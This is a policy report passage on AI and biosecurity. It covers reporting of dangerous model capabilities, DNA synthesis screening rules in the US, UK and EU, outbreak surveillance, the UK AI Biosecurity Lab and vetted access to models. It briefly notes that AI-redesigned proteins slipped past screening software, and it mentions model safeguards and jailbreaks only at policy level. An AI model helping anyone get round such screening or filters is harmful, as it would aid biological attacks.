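A clearing house could also receive more reports than it can read. This is already a problem in computer security, where AI tools now find flaws very quickly. Executive Gov reports that CISA needs more tools because its existing reporting platform can't handle the volume on its own. Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* that Gold Eagle's new software looks for duplicates and helps check whether reports are valid.

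There will probably be fewer biological reports, as long as the clearing house collects only reports of dangerous capabilities and leaves jailbreaks to the developer. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest a standard form and a way to mark reports from known experts so that staff read those first. Under the second idea, an unknown person with an important finding would wait longer, but staff could limit the delay by promising to look at every report within a fixed number of days.

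Some companies might read everyone else's warnings and send none. Warning them still makes the public safer if they fix their models, but the companies that do report may tire of exposing their own weaknesses while their competitors appear to have none. Withholding warnings from companies that don't report would be a poor solution, since their users might be the ones who cause an outbreak. Compulsory reports of serious findings, which O'Brien and colleagues also favour, would make every large developer contribute.

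The hardest objection to answer is that the reports might go to a body that can't act on them. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that a reporting mandate can't substitute for the ability to respond. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order anyone to make them. Coordination may be enough for software, because vendors usually want to fix their products, but it may not be enough when a dangerous biological capability also makes a model more valuable to drug companies.

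O'Brien and colleagues propose deciding in advance which agency leads on each risk. This would help, but a lead agency also needs money it can spend at once, contacts at the DNA companies, and either legal power over the developer or a quick way to reach someone who has it. A weak clearing house would still be better than none, since officials can't begin to prepare for a capability they haven't heard of. But it could give false comfort to developers who treat sending a report as the end of their responsibility.

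The government could test the reporting system before a real finding arrives. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers run crisis simulations with the agencies they would have to work with. Officials could send an invented report through the whole chain, time how long it took to reach a DNA company and a health agency, and check whether they knew what to do with it.

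## What are governments doing to stop or withstand an attack that AI has helped?

Governments are trying to control who can buy synthetic DNA, notice outbreaks sooner and have treatments ready. These defences matter because the safeguards on AI models can fail, and most biological AI models have none. An attacker with all the advice they want still has to obtain physical materials, and if they succeed, doctors can detect and treat the disease. The defences also work against attackers who never used AI, and the medical ones help in natural epidemics. A government can therefore justify paying for them without knowing how much AI helps attackers.

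### How DNA suppliers check an order

Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes DNA synthesis screening from the point of view of a company that does it. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

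Screeners need to check both the sequence and the customer's identity. A vaccine developer and an attacker might want the same sequence, so a screener can't tell the purpose of an order from the sequence alone. Checking only the customer would miss an attacker using a reputable name, or a careless researcher who didn't realise an order was dangerous.

The gene synthesis industry began screening orders voluntarily. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that gene synthesis could be misused, and by the mid-2000s private organisations had developed screening software (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). Many suppliers now follow a common procedure through their consortium. Gammack calls this "largely an honor system", because a supplier that skips the checks saves money and may win orders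 that others refuse.

Even companies that screen orders can miss threats. Comparing orders with known threats works less well when AI has redesigned a protein, as the Microsoft team showed before suppliers updated their software. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that such updates need a permanent budget, since a system that passes a test today may fail a year from now. Benchtop synthesisers are another gap because they make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, where no supplier sees what the customer is making.

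Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, say that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They write for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work. They also think that the usual kind of screening is no longer enough on its own because of new laboratory techniques, and that many current procedures may need further patches because AI agents have become more capable. They are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it becomes much less robust.

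Their goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines will check both orders and customers, and that 90% of providers will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of companies screened and 90% of those did it well, about 72% would stop a dangerous order (0.8 × 0.9). An attacker needs only one of the others, but an attacker who had to choose a company at random would have a 72% chance of being caught on the first order, if companies report what they find.

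Real attackers won't choose at random, so the figure is optimistic. This is why Monrad and colleagues also want policies that keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers are lax. Reporting a suspicious order matters as much as refusing it, since a refused customer can try another supplier.

### The American rules

The United States first linked DNA synthesis screening to research funding in April 2024. According to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, scientists with federal life sciences grants had to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

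They took 15 months longer than that. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national policy, which will take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main changes. Recipients of federal life sciences funding may buy only from certified suppliers, which must:

- screen all but very short sequences with software that NIST has verified
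- verify their customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

Benchtop machines must not run any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and red-team suppliers rather than trusting their statements that they comply. Screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

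Experts interviewed by *Science* mostly welcomed the policy, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the magazine's report. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key wording still vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it covers benchtop machines only if they are new. Manufacturers are encouraged, but not required, to buy back or exchange the many older machines already in laboratories.

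Endy also doubted that NIST would receive enough money for so much work in so little time, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on available funding. This worry is reasonable, since NIST's AI testing centre spent part of 2026 without a director.

The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover private laboratories, companies or individuals. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using federal funding, so much of the benefit depends on suppliers applying the same checks to all their customers. Many probably will, because running two systems would be awkward. But a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for the checks.

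In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would require every company selling synthetic DNA to American customers to screen orders, and would check compliance through audits and simulated attacks. The bill also calls for a review of all federal biosecurity powers and a plan to fill the gaps between them, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

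The House has a related bill, but neither bill had become law by mid-November. NTI wants Congress to combine the two and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027. NTI also wants NIST to test screening software against AI-designed sequences.

In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, signed an open letter asking for compulsory screening. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026), from a think tank that helped organise the letter, presents this as a sign of broad support. But the signatories had interests of their own. The AI companies were asking for rules on another industry, and the DNA makers would gain if their cheaper rivals had to screen too. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026), a policy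 brief, lists regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over its own regulation, among the challenges. A law for every supplier still seems right, because it would remove the advantage companies now gain by skipping checks. The danger of capture is a reason to have NIST test the software, as the new policy does.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain published screening guidance for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA in 2024, but following it is voluntary. In its July 2026 progress report on the Biological Security Strategy, the UK government said it had surveyed how widely people were using the guidance and that it planned to decide within a year whether to give it legal force.

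By August, British ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation, according to Bloomberg's sources in The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. One option was to amend existing laws to require companies that make DNA to verify that customers are legitimate and report suspicious orders to the authorities. This would go further than the American policy if it covered every customer, regardless of who funded the research.

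The plan may take a while to become law. In the July report, Keir Starmer's government promised only to look at options for legislation and to act when Parliament had time. It put the technology department in charge of responsible innovation, which includes screening, but after Andy Burnham became prime minister, he decided to disband that department. British rules would also do little about DNA from abroad unless other countries adopted similar ones.

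The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act includes biosecurity rules that would make screening compulsory for suppliers of synthetic DNA. The European Parliament and EU member states must approve the act before it becomes law.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Recipients of federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Binding as a condition of funding, in stages until October 2027 |
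| US Senate bill | Every supplier that sells synthetic DNA to American customers | Not yet law |
| UK guidance | Suppliers and users of synthetic DNA | Voluntary; ministers are considering a law |
| EU Biotech Act | Suppliers of synthetic DNA in the EU | Proposed |

Hopkins suggests that the American policy could also lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the American market, which would spread the practice faster than a treaty. That is plausible for large exporters, but a company that sells only in its own country would have no such incentive.

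### British policy on biological AI models

Screening would matter less if biological AI models refused to design dangerous sequences, but Britain has no binding rules for these models. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, written for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience before AISI changed its name in 2025, Smith, Rose and colleagues proposed a modest programme. They wanted AISI to assess the risks regularly by reviewing the scientific literature and consulting experts, because they didn't think tests like those used on chatbots were practical yet. They also wanted public funding for safeguards research, and guidelines that developers could promise to follow. They thought nobody understood the risks well enough to decide what a law should cover.

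Some of this has happened. AISI now publishes research on safeguards for biological models, and the government has issued guidance on protecting large collections of human genetic data. The government intends to review whether that guidance should become law. The July report also included a promise to look at legislation on the dual-use risks of "AI-enabled biological capabilities", a phrase that could include both biological models and chatbots.

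In August, ministers were also considering whether to intervene when AI companies work closely with academic institutions that hold large sets of genome data. Regulating these partnerships may be easier than regulating models that people have already downloaded. The government would have to define hazardous data narrowly, because the partnerships also produce new medicines.

### Noticing an outbreak and treating it

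Britain's government published its Biological Security Strategy in 2023, with the goal of making the country resilient to biological threats by 2030. The strategy covers natural outbreaks and accidents as well as attacks. It divides the work into understanding, preventing, detecting and responding to threats.

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak nine days sooner means there are an eighth as many cases when the response begins. Britain has built a wastewater monitoring system across 31 sites, which has supported tests for 12 priority pathogens. Tests like these detect specific microbes, so they could miss a pathogen that someone had modified or newly designed.

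Metagenomics avoids this problem by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, so laboratories don't need to know what they are looking for. Eighteen National Health Service sites are setting up this service for patients with severe respiratory illness, although the government had hoped for up to 30. The service diagnoses patients in seven hours on average, whereas standard tests take two to three days. Eight large hospital sites also send data to a national system, which found microbes suspected of causing disease in more than 90% of about 900 samples last winter. This is a promising start, but an attack could easily begin in a town whose hospital doesn't take part.

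AI already helps with some of this work. The UK Health Security Agency uses biological AI tools to predict which strains of bird flu might jump to people. Researchers at the University of Cambridge have developed what the government describes as the first vaccine designed entirely by AI. It is meant to protect against a whole family of viruses instead of one strain. If it works in people, such a vaccine would be especially useful against a modified virus.

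The British government aims to be able to scale up the development of vaccines and treatments within 100 days. That would be fast by historical standards, but people would still need other protection for more than three months. In March 2026 the government published a pandemic plan with about £1 billion for measures such as vaccines, treatments, testing and surveillance. It also rehearsed its response to an invented virus in the largest exercise of its kind in the country's history, and expects to publish the findings this winter.

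Some of the infrastructure will take much longer. The UK Government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* gives 2034 as the completion date for the new centre at Weybridge, which is mainly for animal and plant diseases, though some of it should be working from 2027. AI models are improving much faster than governments can build high-security laboratories, so defences that can expand quickly, such as sequencing in more hospitals, probably deserve more attention in the next few years.

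### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026 the UK government announced a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative. WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that £100 million is for the new lab and £65 million is for biological surveillance and for medicines and vaccines against priority pathogens.

The lab will use advanced AI to help defenders. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) says the lab will start by detecting new threats earlier and speeding up the development of vaccines, treatments and other medical measures. It will be an independent non-profit advised by a committee of scientists, and the government hopes philanthropists will also contribute. It will work with the three agencies responsible for human health, animal and plant health, and defence science. The medicines regulator will work with it on preparing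 for emergencies and on how to regulate AI-designed medicines.

UK AISI has a different job from the lab and receives its own £120 million from the same spending package. If a new chatbot were unusually good at virology, AISI would test whether an attacker could use that ability and whether the chatbot's safeguards held, while the lab might use the ability to design a vaccine. The Cabinet Office doesn't list AISI among the lab's partners, which seems an omission, because AISI's private findings about what new models make easier would help the lab decide what to prepare for.

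Four companies will support the lab:

| Company | Contribution |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models |
| Anthropic | Up to £100 million in model credits, with access to models and technical support |
| Google DeepMind | Research with the lab, and possibly access to Gemini and scientific models |
| Basecamp Research | Access to its biological AI models and expertise |

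The government describes the lab as backed by up to £300 million, but Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that two-thirds of that is credits rather than cash. The lab can spend the credits only on the donor's own services, so it can't use them to pay a biologist or buy a sequencing machine. The credits also probably cost the companies less to provide than their face value.

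The announcement named no director, site or start date for the lab, and gave no period for spending the £100 million. None of these details appears to have become public by late November. Britain so far has a plan for the lab and promises of money and model access, but the lab is unlikely to help in an outbreak this winter.

### Trusted access for defenders

Defensive labs need trusted access because the public versions of some models can't be used for their work. For example, a scientist designing a vaccine with Claude Fable 5 would repeatedly trigger the filter on virology questions. A developer can remove such a filter for vetted users or give them a non-public model.

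OpenAI will give the lab access through its Rosalind Biodefense programme, and Anthropic has promised trusted access too. The Cabinet Office's announcement doesn't explain who will check the lab's staff, whether scientists at partner agencies will qualify, or which requests the models will accept. The companies and the government need to settle these questions before the lab opens. Approving an entire institution is quicker than approving each person, but it can let in people nobody has checked. Individual approval is safer, but someone has to withdraw it when the person leaves.

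The worst failure would be to approve a user who wanted to do harm. In 2001, letters containing anthrax infected 22 people in the United States, five of whom died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though he died before any trial. A scientist in that job could have passed almost any check of qualifications or employer. The scientists in the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 might have passed one too.

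Developers should limit what each approved person can do. A researcher who works on vaccines for one family of viruses needs detailed answers about that family, but perhaps not about toxins. The developer or the lab can also record how people use the model and look for requests that don't fit the approved project. Approved accounts need ordinary security too, because anyone who stole one would have its owner's access.

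A log of the lab's questions could show which diseases Britain fears most and which defences it lacks. The companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests, but the lab couldn't simply copy that arrangement, because somebody has to watch for misuse. The lab or a security agency could keep the logs and tell the developer only when it found a problem, but the developer would then have to trust the government to catch misuse of its model.

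### Should the companies that raise the risk support the defence?

Two of the lab's main supporters restrict some of their own models because those models might help someone build a biological weapon. Critics could reasonably object that the companies get credit for addressing a problem they helped create. The government is also considering laws on AI and biology, and ministers may be less willing to impose an unwelcome rule on two companies that have just promised up to £200 million to a government project.

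Free credits may also shape the lab's research, because scientists who can use a chatbot for free but must pay for laboratory work will tend to choose projects that suit the chatbot. Gronvall calls DNA screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals. The same argument applies to AI, since a better vaccine design is of little use if nobody can test or manufacture it.

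The case for accepting the support is that defenders need these models and can't easily replace them. Attackers will use the best models they can get, and Britain would need far more than £100 million to build its own. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's uses in biosecurity deserve at least as much attention as its dangers. There is also some fairness in making the companies contribute. A compulsory levy on AI developers would let the government spend the money on anything and owe the companies no favours, but it would need a new law.

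On balance the lab should take the help. Its tasks don't include judging the companies' products, so the conflict of interest is milder than if the companies gave the same support to AISI. Public money should pay for the staff and laboratories, and the lab's tools should run on more than one company's models, so that it could keep working if a company withdrew. The government should also publish the terms of the donations, and shouldn't rely on the lab for advice on regulating its donors.
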